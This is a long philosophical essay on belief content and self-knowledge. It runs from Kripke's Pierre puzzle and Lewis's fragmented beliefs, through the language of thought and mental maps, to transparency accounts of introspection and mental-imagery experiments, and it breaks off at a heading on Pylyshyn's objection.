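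Necessary truths cause the reverse problem. In Stalnaker's example, a person believes that seventeen is prime but not that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees. Both propositions are true in every possible world, so under these definitions they have the same content, and anyone who believes anything believes both. The same definitions imply that people believe every consequence of their beliefs. Stich remarks in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that mathematics would be much less of a challenge if they did.

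Stalnaker tried to keep the theory by reinterpreting belief reports. He suggested that in exceptional cases, a report attributes a belief about the words in its content sentence. In some possible worlds, people use the words "Hobbes has squared the circle" to express a truth, because the words have different meanings there. If Hobbes believed that this sentence was true, he believed something possible. A student who memorises a theorem without understanding it may well have a belief of this kind. But Hobbes knew what circles and squares were. In any world where his sentence expresses a truth, at least one of its words has a meaning he did not think it had. If we include his beliefs about the meanings, *B* is empty again.

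### Pierre

Better reasoning would have exposed Hobbes's mistake in geometry. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), Saul Kripke described a man whose beliefs seem to contradict each other although his reasoning is faultless. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a famous distant city called "Londres", and says sincerely, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to a shabby part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbours without translating anything, and learns to call the place "London". He now says, "London is not pretty." He does not realise that the two names refer to the same city, and he still stands by what he said in French.

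Kripke uses two everyday principles to get from Pierre's words to his beliefs. The first, the disquotational principle, is that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to "London is pretty" on reflection believes that London is pretty. A parallel principle holds for French. The second, the principle of translation, is that a sentence that expresses a truth in one language still expresses a truth when correctly translated into another. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty.

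It is awkward to reject either the report that Pierre believes London is pretty or the report that he believes it is not. He once believed that London was pretty, as surely as any Frenchman ever did, and he has not changed his mind. But he now uses English just as his neighbours do, and they clearly believe that London is not pretty. If an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, nobody would hesitate to say he shared their belief, and losing his memories could hardly have given him a new one. Rejecting both reports raises both problems. If we accept both, Pierre has contradictory beliefs, though he may be a leading logician who would never tolerate a contradiction he could find.

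One popular response, according to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, is that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. They do, but a variant of the story shows why this response is not enough. Suppose that in France Pierre said only that if New York is pretty, Londres is pretty too. In London he says that London is not pretty. By the usual principles, he believes both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. Yet he does not draw that conclusion, and Kripke points out that it would be a fallacy for him to do so. The belief reports therefore lead us to expect an inference that a careful thinker in Pierre's position would refuse to make.

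Kripke argues that the puzzle can arise even if Pierre associates the same description with both names, so we cannot explain it by saying that he thinks of London under two descriptions, as the enchanting city he heard about and as the ugly place where he lives. Pierre may think of each city as the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace, provided he also supposes that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham" is a different palace. Banning the translation of names would not help either. The ban would have to cover words such as "lapin" and "rabbit", since Pierre might take those to name two similar species, and the puzzle can arise within one language anyway. For example, Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski, and later of a Polish prime minister named Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians are musical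 and concludes that there were two. He then assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind, and to "Paderewski had no musical talent" when he has the statesman in mind.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, used the story to refute the simplest way of applying possible worlds to belief reports. On that analysis, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" means that he believes the proposition expressed by "London is pretty". This proposition is true in exactly the worlds where London itself is pretty, and beliefs are inconsistent if no world makes them all true. The analysis therefore implies that Pierre is inconsistent, which he is not.

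Lewis then argues that it fails even for one belief at a time. He imagines a world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French called it "Londres" and praised it truthfully. London meanwhile decayed until only slums remained. Pierre's experiences and behavior are the same as in reality. He hears of a beautiful Londres, moves to an ugly London, and says the same things. If somebody convinced him that this was the real world, nothing in it would surprise him. This world fits his beliefs perfectly, yet London is not pretty there. Lewis concludes that the content sentence "London is pretty" does not give the object of Pierre's belief, even though the report that he believes it is true.

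Pierre differs from Hobbes because there are possible worlds in which everything is as Pierre takes it to be, and they contain two cities. His notional world is consistent. The contradiction arises only when a speaker who knows that there is one city reports both beliefs with our name "London", which refers to the real city each time. Lewis accepts that "believes that London is pretty" partly describes Pierre's relation to London. Someone who grew up on a distant duplicate of the earth could be exactly like Pierre inside and have no beliefs about London.

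### Separate compartments and impossible worlds

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis describes inconsistent beliefs he once held himself. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis denies that he believed their conjunction, or that he believed everything. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him on different occasions. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment and the belief about the railway to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both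 ran roughly northeast–southwest.

On this reply, one set of worlds is not enough to describe a person, but several sets may be. Each fragment has its own non-empty set *B*, and the usual logic holds inside it. But a list of contents leaves out which beliefs the person uses together. Lewis attributes the division to something about how the beliefs are stored or used, so he explains the failure of an inference by facts about form or process.

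Dividing beliefs into compartments explains Lewis's railway case much better than it explains Hobbes or Pierre. Hobbes had a single belief that is true in no world, so no consistent fragment can contain it. One could try to break it into steps that are each possible but that he never checked together. Lewis treats inconsistent stories similarly in *Truth in Fiction*, by extracting consistent fragments from them, but he allows that this may fail in the hardest cases. Pierre's case is different because he can think about Londres and London at once, and even remark that Londres must be far nicer. He therefore does not keep his two beliefs apart as Lewis kept the street and the railway apart.

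A second reply admits impossible worlds. If there are worlds in which Hobbes squares the circle and others in which 189 is prime, the two beliefs can have different contents, and neither has to imply everything. The problem with this reply depends on which rules hold in the worlds. If a conjunction is still true in a world only when both its parts are, and similar rules hold for the other logical words, some equivalent sentences will still have the same content. Soames argued in 1987 that versions of the original problem return whatever circumstances a theorist chooses for sentences to be true in. If the worlds follow no rules, a theorist can separate any two sentences, but has almost no way to specify an impossible world except by listing the sentences that are true in it. The differences between contents then just match the differences between sentences, and we can no longer predict that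 Ana, having accepted what her neighbour told her, will expect the bakery to be open.

### Structured contents and sentences in the head

On the other traditional view, which goes back to Frege and Russell, propositions have parts. On Russell's version, the proposition that London is pretty contains London itself and the property of being pretty. The belief about seventeen and the belief about triangles then have different contents, because one contains a number and the other a kind of figure. Hobbes's belief also has its own content, although it is true in no world.

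However, Russell's version does not help with Pierre, because London is the object in both of his beliefs. Frege would replace the city in the proposition with a way of thinking of it. This makes Pierre's two beliefs consistent, but it needs an account of what makes two ways of thinking different. The usual account is that the thinker associates different descriptions with the names, and Kripke's argument about Buckingham Palace is directed at it. Stalnaker notes a related problem. "All woodchucks are groundhogs" has the same structure as "All groundhogs are groundhogs", and its parts mean the same, since the two words name one animal. But a person may accept the second sentence and doubt the first.

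Stalnaker thinks we read too much theory into ordinary belief reports if we expect the believer's state to match any structure in the belief's content. He imagines Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Angus says so when asked, and he chooses Liverpool when he wants the shorter trip. If he stores this information in a mental map and consults it to answer the question, we would still say he believes it. If a report were true only when something in Angus's head had the structure of the English sentence, neither he nor we would have much right to be confident about his beliefs.

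Perhaps the structure in a report describes how the believer is disposed to express the belief, whatever goes on inside the believer. Stalnaker finds this view more promising. It would explain how Hobbes could accept one sentence and reject an equivalent one. But the view implies that only speakers have beliefs of this kind. People readily attribute beliefs to dogs and infants, and Stalnaker imagines Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind, yet observe, calculate and experiment. They seem to have beliefs without being disposed to tell anyone about them.

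The most ambitious reply is that the structure is in the head. In 1975, Jerry Fodor set out the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking takes place in an inner language with its own words and grammar. This language need not resemble English, and its sentences would be patterns in the brain. Stich suggests that a brain state would count as such a sentence only if it had parts that correspond to words, and relations among those parts that correspond to grammatical relations, such as one word following another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), belief on this view involves three things: a thinker, an inner sentence, and the proposition that the sentence expresses. The sentence is a belief rather than a desire because of how the mind uses it. For example, perception may typically produce it, and reasoning may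 combine it with desires to produce action.

The inner-sentence view handles both hard cases. On this view, Hobbes had an inner sentence meaning that he had squared the circle, and he could have it even though it is true in no possible world. Pierre has two inner names for London. A process that responds only to the form of his sentences will detect no contradiction between "*L*₁ is pretty" and "*L*₂ is not pretty", and it will not combine "If New York is pretty, *L*₁ is pretty" with "*L*₂ is not pretty" to conclude anything about New York. Peter, similarly, has two inner names where English has one. But this explanation rests entirely on the form of the inner sentences, and a report such as "Pierre believes that London is pretty" does not reveal which of his inner names is involved, or that he has two.

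### Systematic thoughts and mental maps

Fodor argued that the sentences we use to report beliefs are still a good guide to the structure of thought. His argument, which he published with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, starts from the observation that anyone who can think that Ana phoned Ben can also think that Ben phoned Ana. The same holds for almost any relation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn call this pattern "systematicity". If each thought were an unstructured whole, the pattern would be a strange coincidence, since a mind might easily be capable of one thought and not the other. But if the thought that Ana phoned Ben has separate parts for Ana, for Ben and for phoning, anyone who has those parts and can rearrange them can think both thoughts. English sentences are systematic for the same reason. Fodor concludes that thoughts also have parts and a grammar, and that the words in a content sentence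 show roughly what those parts are.

This is a better argument than one from the grammar of belief reports alone, because it depends on what people are able to think. But much of the evidence comes from what people can say and understand, so it cannot be extended directly to animals or infants. Researchers would have to test whether an animal or infant that can learn that one thing stands in some relation to another can also learn the reverse.

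David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, and later Elisabeth Camp, replied that maps are systematic too. If a map with movable markers can show the shop north of the bakery, it can also show the bakery north of the shop by swapping the markers. A map also has recurring parts and rules for combining them, but its parts do not correspond to the parts of sentences. On a map of Britain, the positions of Edinburgh, Liverpool and London show that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, with no separate mark for that fact. The same positions represent many other facts, and moving Liverpool changes all its distances at once. On Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's view, a person's beliefs about the world form one large map of this sort, and a belief report picks out one of the many things the map represents.

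Fodor held that a system made up only of images could not account for judging that something is true, and his objection also bears on maps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone judges that a blue box sits on a red one but does not judge that the red box is underneath. It is hard to see how an image could represent only the first judgment. A defender of maps may doubt the example, since people who make the first judgment are nearly always ready to make the second. Denials, generalisations and "if" sentences are harder to explain. Camp accepts that ordinary maps have limits here, though a map-maker can extend them with new conventions. A mind could also combine maps with sentences, for instance by joining two maps with an inner "or" when it has not decided which is right.

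Systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange, but it does not favour sentences over maps. Maps can also represent two of the cases above. Pierre's map has two dots, labelled "Londres" and "London", where an accurate map has one. Lewis had two maps of Princeton, and no single accurate map could show the street and the railway running as he believed they did. Hobbes's belief best supports the view that thoughts are more like sentences, because it was about what a general method of construction could achieve, and no drawing of a particular circle and square represents that.

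### What a report has to add

Kripke grants that we can describe Pierre's situation completely by saying that Pierre believes the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, and does not realise that they are the same city. But Kripke insists that this doesn't answer his question, which was whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Perhaps that question has no good yes-or-no answer. A short belief report works well when the believer and the speaker keep track of things in the same way, but Pierre counts two cities where the speaker counts one. The longer description is more useful for explaining and predicting what Pierre does. If a cousin writes to him in French to suggest a holiday in Londres, we can use that description to predict that he will be delighted and will ask how to get there.

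The missing information differs from case to case. For Pierre, a report has to include how he identifies the city and that he believes it is two cities. For Lewis, it has to include which of his beliefs he used together, since he might have given one direction for the railway when thinking about trains and implied another when thinking about the street. Hobbes's critics needed to know which construction he relied on and which steps he accepted. With that information, Wallis could predict what Hobbes would defend next, even though Hobbes was not right in any possible world.

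These additions go beyond truth conditions, but they still leave much of the form open. We can learn that Pierre treats London as two cities by listening to him in both languages, but we would need other evidence to find out whether he does so with two inner names or two dots on an inner map.

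## Finding out what one believes by looking at the world: Evans's question about war

Other people find out what Pierre believes from what he says and does. Pierre can usually say what he believes without observing himself this way, and philosophers disagree about how.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans wrote that if someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to the same outward phenomena as he would if asked whether there will be one. He considers governments and armies rather than his own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency method. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), Gertler explains the metaphor as looking through the belief to the state of affairs it concerns.

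Suppose a friend asks Ana whether she believes the shop is shut. She can answer in three steps.

1. She replaces the question about herself with the question "Is the shop shut?"
2. She answers that question as she normally would, for example by remembering that it is Sunday.
3. If the answer is yes, she puts "I believe that" in front of it.

Evans's claim that we must answer questions about our beliefs by looking at the world is too strong. Gertler points out that somebody could instead remember telling a friend that morning that she feared a war was coming. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, add that a person can know, without thinking about armies, that she has never considered the matter and has no view. The question about the world and the question about belief can also have different answers. Silins, in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, gives the example of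 rain a month from now. He would answer "maybe" if asked whether it will rain, but "no" if asked whether he believes it will. Most philosophers therefore defend the weaker claim that people can, and usually do, find out what they believe by looking at the world.

Robert Gordon, who proposed the simulation account of how we understand other people, calls his version of Evans's procedure an "ascent routine". *Self Knowledge Without Introspection* describes how he extends it to others by having the speaker go through the same steps from the other person's imagined position. According to *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, Gordon thinks a speaker can reliably add "I believe that" to an assertion without having a full concept of belief. A small child could therefore answer correctly when her father asks what she thinks, even if she cannot yet explain what thinking is.

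### Byrne's rule

Alex Byrne turns the method into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, take opposite sides on whether someone who moves from *p* to "I believe that *p*" is making an inference. Byrne thinks so. In Ana's case the inference would be:

- The shop is shut.
- Therefore, I believe that the shop is shut.

The premise neither guarantees the conclusion nor makes it likely, since countless shops are shut without Ana believing anything about them. But the conclusion is true whenever Ana draws it, because nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise. If she reasons from "the shop is shut", she believes that the shop is shut, as her conclusion says, even if the shop is open. Byrne calls the inference "strongly self-verifying". The inference from *p* to "I know that *p*" lacks this feature,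 because a person can believe *p* without knowing it.

In an example that Byrne takes from André Gallois, a man believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so. The belief is unjustified and, let us suppose, false, but he still knows that he has it. This seems to conflict with the common view that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. That view comes from cases, named after Edmund Gettier, in which a person's justified belief is true only by luck. For example, someone may read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Byrne suggests that such beliefs fall short of knowledge because they could easily have been false. A belief that could not easily have been false is "safe", and the man's belief about his own belief is safe because he could not have reasoned from the premise that he will meet the stranger without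 believing it.

Byrne concedes that a safe belief may still fall short of knowledge. He thinks people plainly do find out what they believe this way, so we should assume the method gives them knowledge unless there is a strong reason to deny it. The rule would also explain why we are more reliable about our own beliefs than about other people's, and why the method works only in our own case. If the shop is shut and Ana infers from this that André believes it is, she will often be wrong.

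Matthew Boyle calls the inference "mad". If Ana asks herself why she thinks she believes the shop is shut, "because it is shut" does not answer her question. Conlan and colleagues argue that a person who relies on such a bad reason does not gain knowledge, however safe the resulting belief is. They also doubt that anyone follows the rule. Either the star Proxima Centauri has more than two planets or it does not, so the rule requires us to believe that we believe one or the other. Nobody does this or feels at fault for not doing it. We could change the rule to "if you have concluded that *p*, believe that you believe that *p*", but to apply it Ana would already have to know what she had concluded.

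A defender could say that Ana is simply disposed to move from *p* to "I believe that *p*" when someone asks. This avoids both objections, since she need not treat *p* as a reason or form beliefs about distant planets. But Conlan and colleagues point out that a special mechanism would presumably have to explain this disposition, and Byrne wanted to explain self-knowledge without one.

### What Ana learns and what she does not

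Ana thinks about the shop and never examines the form of her belief. She may use a mental map or an inner sentence to answer the question, depending on how she stores the information, but her answer in either case is "the shop is shut". Similarly, Pierre can use the method in both his languages without finding out whether he has two inner names for London or two dots on an inner map.

The method does not reveal the process that produced a belief either. Gertler believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark and can say so at once, although she does not remember how she learned it. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich describe studies in which young children found out what was in a drawer by seeing it, hearing about it or working it out from a simple clue. The three-year-olds knew what was in the drawer, but they often claimed to have seen it when somebody had told them about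 it.

Ana may notice a picture of a lowered shutter coming to mind as she answers. But the three steps don't use this picture, so if she knows that she pictured something, she knows it in some way other than by following these steps.

### Knowing what one thinks without knowing that one thinks it

Fred Dretske believed that introspection reveals even less than this. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, he argues that a person might know by introspection what she thinks, but not that she thinks it. The words "I believe" in Ana's answer would then need a different source from "the shop is shut".

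Dretske was trying to solve a problem about content. He held that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's relations to things outside her head. On a simple version of this view, nobody can think about peanuts without having had some contact with them. If Ana could know by introspection alone that she was thinking about peanuts, she could apparently work out with her eyes closed that peanuts exist, or once did. Dretske's solution is that by introspection she knows only that it is *peanuts* she is thinking about, and she has to find out in some other way that she is thinking.

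Dretske suggested that we may know by introspection what we think, but not that we think it. Many people told him that this made no sense, so he offered some examples. Three-year-old Suzy does not yet understand what it is to believe something, but we can find out whether she thinks the dog is loose by asking her "Is the dog loose?" Critics objected that Suzy knows only something about a dog, which happens to be what she thinks. Dretske then added a case in which the person has all the relevant concepts. Clyde's friend Harold telephones to say he is going on holiday. Several practical jokers like to ring Clyde and imitate Harold perfectly, so Clyde traces the call to make sure it is him. Clyde knows what Harold said because he heard it, but he knows that it was Harold because he traced the call. Perhaps, similarly, we know what we think by introspection and know that we think it in some other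 way.

Dretske also uses the example of a thermometer. If the pointer is at 70, its position carries the information that the instrument represents the temperature as 70 degrees. But nothing about the pointer shows that the object represents temperature at all, since it might be a badly designed wind gauge or a paperweight. To find out whether it does, one would have to learn what its makers designed it for.

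If Dretske is right, introspection gives us only the contents of our thoughts, so the disputed premise of the argument about form is true. But he says he set out only to show that his hypothesis is intelligible, and he adds only a few remarks in favour of its truth. Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, admit that the theory can seem implausible. Ana seems to know immediately whether she believes that the shop is shut or merely fears it. The content is the same in both cases, so on Dretske's view she would have to discover the difference by some method other than introspection. He suggests that we may first have learned from parents or teachers that we think, but it is hard to see how they could have told Ana whether she believes or fears something this morning.

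### Finding a belief or creating one

Suppose someone asks Gertler whether she believes it is raining, and she has no opinion. If she follows Evans's method, she looks out of the window, sees rain, and says "I believe that it is raining." This is true now, but it was false when she heard the question. Gertler compares the method to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You end up with a true belief about your toes, but you don't learn whether they were wiggling before you tried. Nishi Shah and David Velleman made the related point in 2005 that someone who wants to know whether she already believes something should not open a new investigation into whether it is true.

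Byrne replies that the method does not require a new investigation. He remembers that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and from this he knows that he believes it, without having to weigh the evidence again. So Gertler could answer the question about rain without going to the window.

Gertler thinks this reply gives up what was distinctive about the method. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but it seems natural to say that they believe there are none. To find out whether she already believed this, a person has to rely on what she knew before the question came up, for instance that nobody lives there. Gertler compares her to a diner facing a mirrored wall whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. The diner is interested in someone behind her, but she has to look forwards, because turning round wouldn't show her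 what she can see in the mirror. Similarly, the person is interested in the moon but has to use only information in her own mind, which Gertler counts as looking inward.

This seems to stretch the meaning of "looking inward". A person can stay away from the window and think about the weather without examining any of her beliefs about it. Gertler replies that she must still be able to tell stored information from new information, and that this already requires some knowledge of her own mind. Even if that is right, she is still consulting information about the moon or the weather, and she learns nothing about how her mind stores it.

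### Stored beliefs that the method misses

Gertler's other main example is Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now considers this a silly superstition, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. If Nick asks himself whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will answer no, and conclude that he does not believe it does. Gertler thinks he still believes it, because the belief explains what he does. He could discover this by vividly imagining that he has spilt salt and noticing how frightened he feels.

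One reply is that Nick's attitude is not a belief. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such attitudes "aliefs", which affect what people do but persist in people who sincerely reject them. Another reply is that Nick believes spilt salt is harmless, since he says so and argues with his superstitious relatives. Gertler accepts that he may believe this too, in which case he has contradictory beliefs and the method reveals only one of them.

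The method can also fail when no superstition is involved. In an example Gertler bases loosely on work by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When somebody asks her about it, she happens to be worried about money and thinks of his poor prospects, so she answers that she doubts they will ever marry. Most of what supports her long-standing belief doesn't affect her answer because it is hard to put into words. Wilson and Kraft found that people who think about the reasons for their feelings often change their attitude to match the reasons they come up with, so Lucy may even lose the belief she was trying to report.

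These cases limit Byrne's guarantee. When Lucy says that she believes they will not marry, she is right about the judgment she has just made, but she may not have believed it yesterday and may not act on it tomorrow. Silins therefore treats a conscious judgment as good but fallible evidence of a lasting belief. Byrne defends the method only as the usual way to find out what one believes, and like Richard Moran he sets aside repressed beliefs. The method is probably reliable for beliefs about shops and capital cities, but much less reliable for beliefs about family, love and fear.

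### Confidence, desires and intentions

Beliefs also come in degrees. Someone may be 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and roughly know this about herself. Tang argues in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs* that people often cannot find out how confident they are of something by asking how likely it is. Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, and she is 50% confident that it will land heads. If she asks herself what the objective chance of heads is, she will correctly answer that it is either 1 or 0, but she cannot work out from that how confident she is. She could say that heads is 50% likely, but if this only means that she is 50% confident, she has answered a question about herself, not the coin.

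Byrne later added a rule that if a belief has strong support, one should conclude that one holds it with high confidence. Conlan and colleagues object that someone can have strong support for a belief without being confident in it, so this rule, unlike the original, does not guarantee a true answer. If people relied on this rule, they would know how confident they are much less securely than they know what they believe, which Conlan and colleagues find implausible.

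For desires, Byrne suggests asking which option is desirable. Someone choosing between going to a concert and crocheting at home thinks about the concert and the crochet, not about her urges. But a person may judge a trip to the dentist desirable without wanting to go.

For intentions, Byrne proposes an inference from "I will do it" to "I intend to do it". A runner may know that a marathon will wear down her shoes without intending to wear them down, so she must not draw the inference there. Byrne's answer is that she should not draw it if she thinks her belief about what she will do rests on good evidence. But then she has to know something about the basis of her belief, and so about the process that produced it, which the original rule did not require.

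### Making up one's mind

Moran thinks that Byrne and his critics misunderstand the transparency method because they treat it as a way of detecting something. In *Looking Without to See Within*, an article for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Edward Mark explains Moran's distinction with two questions about dinner. A dinner guest who wonders what he will eat has to find out what the host is cooking, while a restaurant customer who knows the menu only has to decide. Moran holds that when we ask what we believe, we are normally like the customer. The question becomes what to believe, and we settle it by considering what is true. Ana has made up her mind that the shop is shut, and that is how she knows she believes it.

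Byrne objects that people have usually made up their minds long before anyone asks, as he had about Obama. Antonia Peacocke raises a different problem in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*. When critics asked Moran why the method gives us knowledge, he replied that anyone who deliberates is entitled to assume that her reasons determine what she believes. But he also says that they often don't, and when they don't, someone who knows her well may be a better judge of her beliefs than she is.

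Boyle goes further and argues that believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state. When Ana judges "I believe that the shop is shut", she makes explicit something she already tacitly knew, rather than inferring it from a fact about the shop. This avoids the "mad" inference and leaves no gap between the belief and the knowledge in which a mistake could arise. But it also implies that nobody can have a belief without knowing it in some sense. Peacocke finds this hard to accept, since people are sometimes surprised to discover that they believe something. Boyle has to say that Nick knew all along that he believed in the bad luck, though he could consciously access neither the belief nor the knowledge of it.

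Moran's and Boyle's views do not settle the disputed premise. If Ana knows what she believes because she made up her mind about whether the shop was shut, that does not tell her which form her belief takes, because she did not also decide whether to think so in words or pictures. But both philosophers limit their accounts to attitudes that depend on our reasons. Boyle expects to need a different explanation of how we know our sensations, and that explanation might also apply to mental images.

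### A mechanism that copies beliefs

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that people do detect their own beliefs. They describe the mind as containing a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". The boxes stand for ways the mind uses representations, not places in the brain. A representation is in the Belief Box if the mind uses it as a belief, for example by reasoning from it. Their theory adds a Monitoring Mechanism, which copies a representation from the Belief Box, inserts the copy into the blank in "I believe that ___", and puts the result in the Belief Box. For desires, it copies a representation from the Desire Box, inserts the copy into "I desire that ___", and puts the result in the Belief Box too.

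Suppose Ana's belief is an inner sentence, *S*, which means that the shop is shut. The mechanism produces "I believe that *S*", and Ana now believes that she believes the shop is shut. This new belief contains a copy of *S*, but *S* is about a shop, and nothing in the new belief describes *S* itself. Similarly, a clerk could photocopy a note in a language he cannot read onto a sheet headed "The customer states that". The sheet would correctly report what the customer states and reproduce every letter of the note, but it would contain no information about which language the note is in.

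Nichols and Stich say that their theory does not require beliefs to be sentences. If Ana's belief is a map, the mechanism could copy the map into a frame that means "I believe that things are like this". Her new belief would contain a map, but having it would not make her believe that the original belief is a map. A map also represents many facts at once, so the mechanism would have to pick out one fact to produce a belief about the shop alone, and perhaps turn that fact into a sentence, which would not have the original belief's form.

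This mechanism would therefore give Ana more knowledge than Dretske allows without revealing the form of her representation. Because it treats the two boxes differently, she can know whether she believes or desires that the shop is shut. But the theory allows for another mechanism that detects whether a representation is a sentence or a map and produces a belief about that. Nichols and Stich already suggest separate, more complex mechanisms for perception. Their theory is compatible with the disputed premise but does not support it.

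They also cite evidence that people know something about their own mental processes. In an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, participants saw two letters, such as R and P, and said whether the letters were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through stretches of the alphabet, such as L to T, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they reported. They seem to have known which letters came to mind, though not what brought each one to mind. Nichols and Stich think that when people explain what caused their behaviour, they rely on the same theory of mind they use for others, and make mistakes if it is faulty. Others, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, hold that people use such a theory even to find out what they currently believe.

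Byrne and the supporters of a special mechanism disagree about how mental abilities break down. If a separate mechanism detected our beliefs, an injury could destroy it and leave everything else intact. There would then be rational people who had to work out their own beliefs from their behaviour, as they do with other people's. Byrne says that no such people exist, and concludes that ordinary rationality is enough for self-knowledge. Nichols and Stich suggest that the ability to detect one's own mental states and the ability to understand other people's can break down separately, and that this may happen in some cases of schizophrenia and autism. Studies of such patients could help decide between the two views.

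The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives a bigger role to how mental states feel. Nichols and Stich call his account "phenomenological" and argue that it is implausible on both interpretations they can find. Believing the shop is shut does not obviously feel like anything. But if people do recognise their mental states partly by how those states feel, introspection reveals something besides content, and what it reveals might differ between thinking in words and thinking in pictures. Of the views discussed here, Goldman's gives the most reason to doubt the premise.

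### Seeing a hawk

The transparency method would support the premise if it were our only way of knowing our own minds. Byrne comes closest to claiming this, because he extends the method to perception, imagination and memory, and rejects inner detection. Perception is a difficult case for him. Conlan and colleagues consider the rule "if there is a hawk over there, believe that you see a hawk". Someone who followed it would often be wrong, because she might only have heard the hawk or been told about it.

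Byrne's rule for seeing therefore starts from facts as vision presents them, in what he calls "the language of vision". He assumes that people normally come to accept such facts only by seeing, so someone who starts from such a fact about a hawk will usually be right to conclude that she sees one. Conlan and colleagues reply that she must then be able to tell a fact presented by vision from the same fact presented in another way, and that she could apparently do this only by looking inward at her experience.

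If Byrne is right that what we see has a special kind of content, a person can tell from that content alone that she is seeing, and the premise holds. If Conlan and colleagues are right, she is aware of how she represents the hawk as well as what she represents. Byrne explains visual imagination in a similar way, so the same dispute arises when Ana says she pictured the shutter.

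## Whether people know the form of their thoughts: mental images and sampled experience

When Ana says she pictured the lowered shutter, she seems to report the form of her thought as well as its content. She may mean only that thinking about the shop was a little like seeing it, or she may mean that something in her head resembles a picture, with parts arranged like the shutter's. Her experience could be like seeing even if her brain stored the shutter as a list of facts about its colour, height and position, in which case the second claim would be false.

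According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, in much of their discussion philosophers and scientists still assume, often without saying so, that mental images must be inner pictures if they exist at all. Nobody can look at another person's images, so in the 1970s psychologists began timing how long people take to do tasks with them.

### Turning shapes and crossing an island

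Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of solid objects built from cubes and asked them to decide whether the two objects in each pair had the same shape. In half the pairs they did, but they usually faced different ways. In the rest, the objects were mirror images, so turning one could not make it match the other. For matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second when both faced the same way to more than four seconds when they were 180 degrees apart. The participants said that they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and their response times fit that description.

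The effect still appears in recent work. In an experiment in *Varieties of imagery and perception* (2025), people took 1,372 milliseconds on average when they had to imagine turning a shape by 90 degrees, and 1,604 when the turn was 135 degrees.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such findings seemed to threaten the comparison of the mind with a digital computer, because they suggested that some thinking uses analog representations, which change smoothly with what they represent. Shepard and Metzler's results also raise a difficulty for the idea of inner pictures. People took no longer to compare objects turned in depth than objects turned in the plane of the page, even though turning a picture on the page never brings a hidden side into view. If something in their heads turned, it represented a solid object and was more than a copy of the drawing.

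Stephen Kosslyn found in 1973 that people took longer to shift their attention between distant parts of an imagined speedboat than between near ones. However, distant parts also have more parts between them, so his participants might have been working through a list of parts. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser separated distance from the number of parts in between in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978). Students imagined three letters on a line and "looked" from one end to a named letter. They took longer when the letter was farther away, even when no other letter lay in between.

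Their best-known experiment used a map of an invented island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. These seven places make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students practised drawing the map until they could put every place within 6.4 millimetres of its true position. They then pictured the map, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If the second place was on the island, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. Across the 21 pairs, the correlation between distance and average response time was .97.

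Kosslyn and his colleagues concluded that images are "quasi-pictorial". They meant that an image represents distances as the states behind the experience of seeing do, and that people can scan across those distances. They did not claim that anyone has an island of measurable width in the head.

In the same experiment, several students reported that they had to slow down among four places crowded together at the lower left of the imagined map, but their times showed no slowing. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as a further reason for caution about how people interpret their own introspections.

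### Pylyshyn's objection

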